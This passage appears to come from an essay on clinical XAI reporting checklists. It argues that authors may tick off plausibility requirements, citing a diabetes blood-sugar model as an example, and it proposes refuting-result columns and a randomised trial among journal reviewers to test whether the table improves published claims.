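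A more serious risk is that authors will treat the table as another box to tick, as has already happened with CLIX-M. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* describes a model that predicts blood sugar in people with diabetes. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers searched the literature for support for its thresholds, such as a body temperature of 36 °C. The researchers conclude that the patterns reflect "mechanistic clinical relationships rather than coincidental correlations" and so satisfy the checklist's requirement for plausibility. Agreement with protocols and earlier papers does meet that requirement, but it can't establish that the patterns reflect mechanisms.

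*Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* makes the general point that a completed reporting checklist can't replace external validation or evidence that a model is useful. The column of refuting results should make box-ticking harder, because authors have to say what would have changed their minds and show that they looked for it. Some will still choose a test they are sure to pass, so a reviewer can ask how a deliberately wrong model does on it.

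Nobody has shown that a table like this would improve published claims. A journal could test this by giving the table to the reviewers of a randomly chosen half of its submissions. Readers who don't know which half a paper came from would then judge whether its claims match its evidence.
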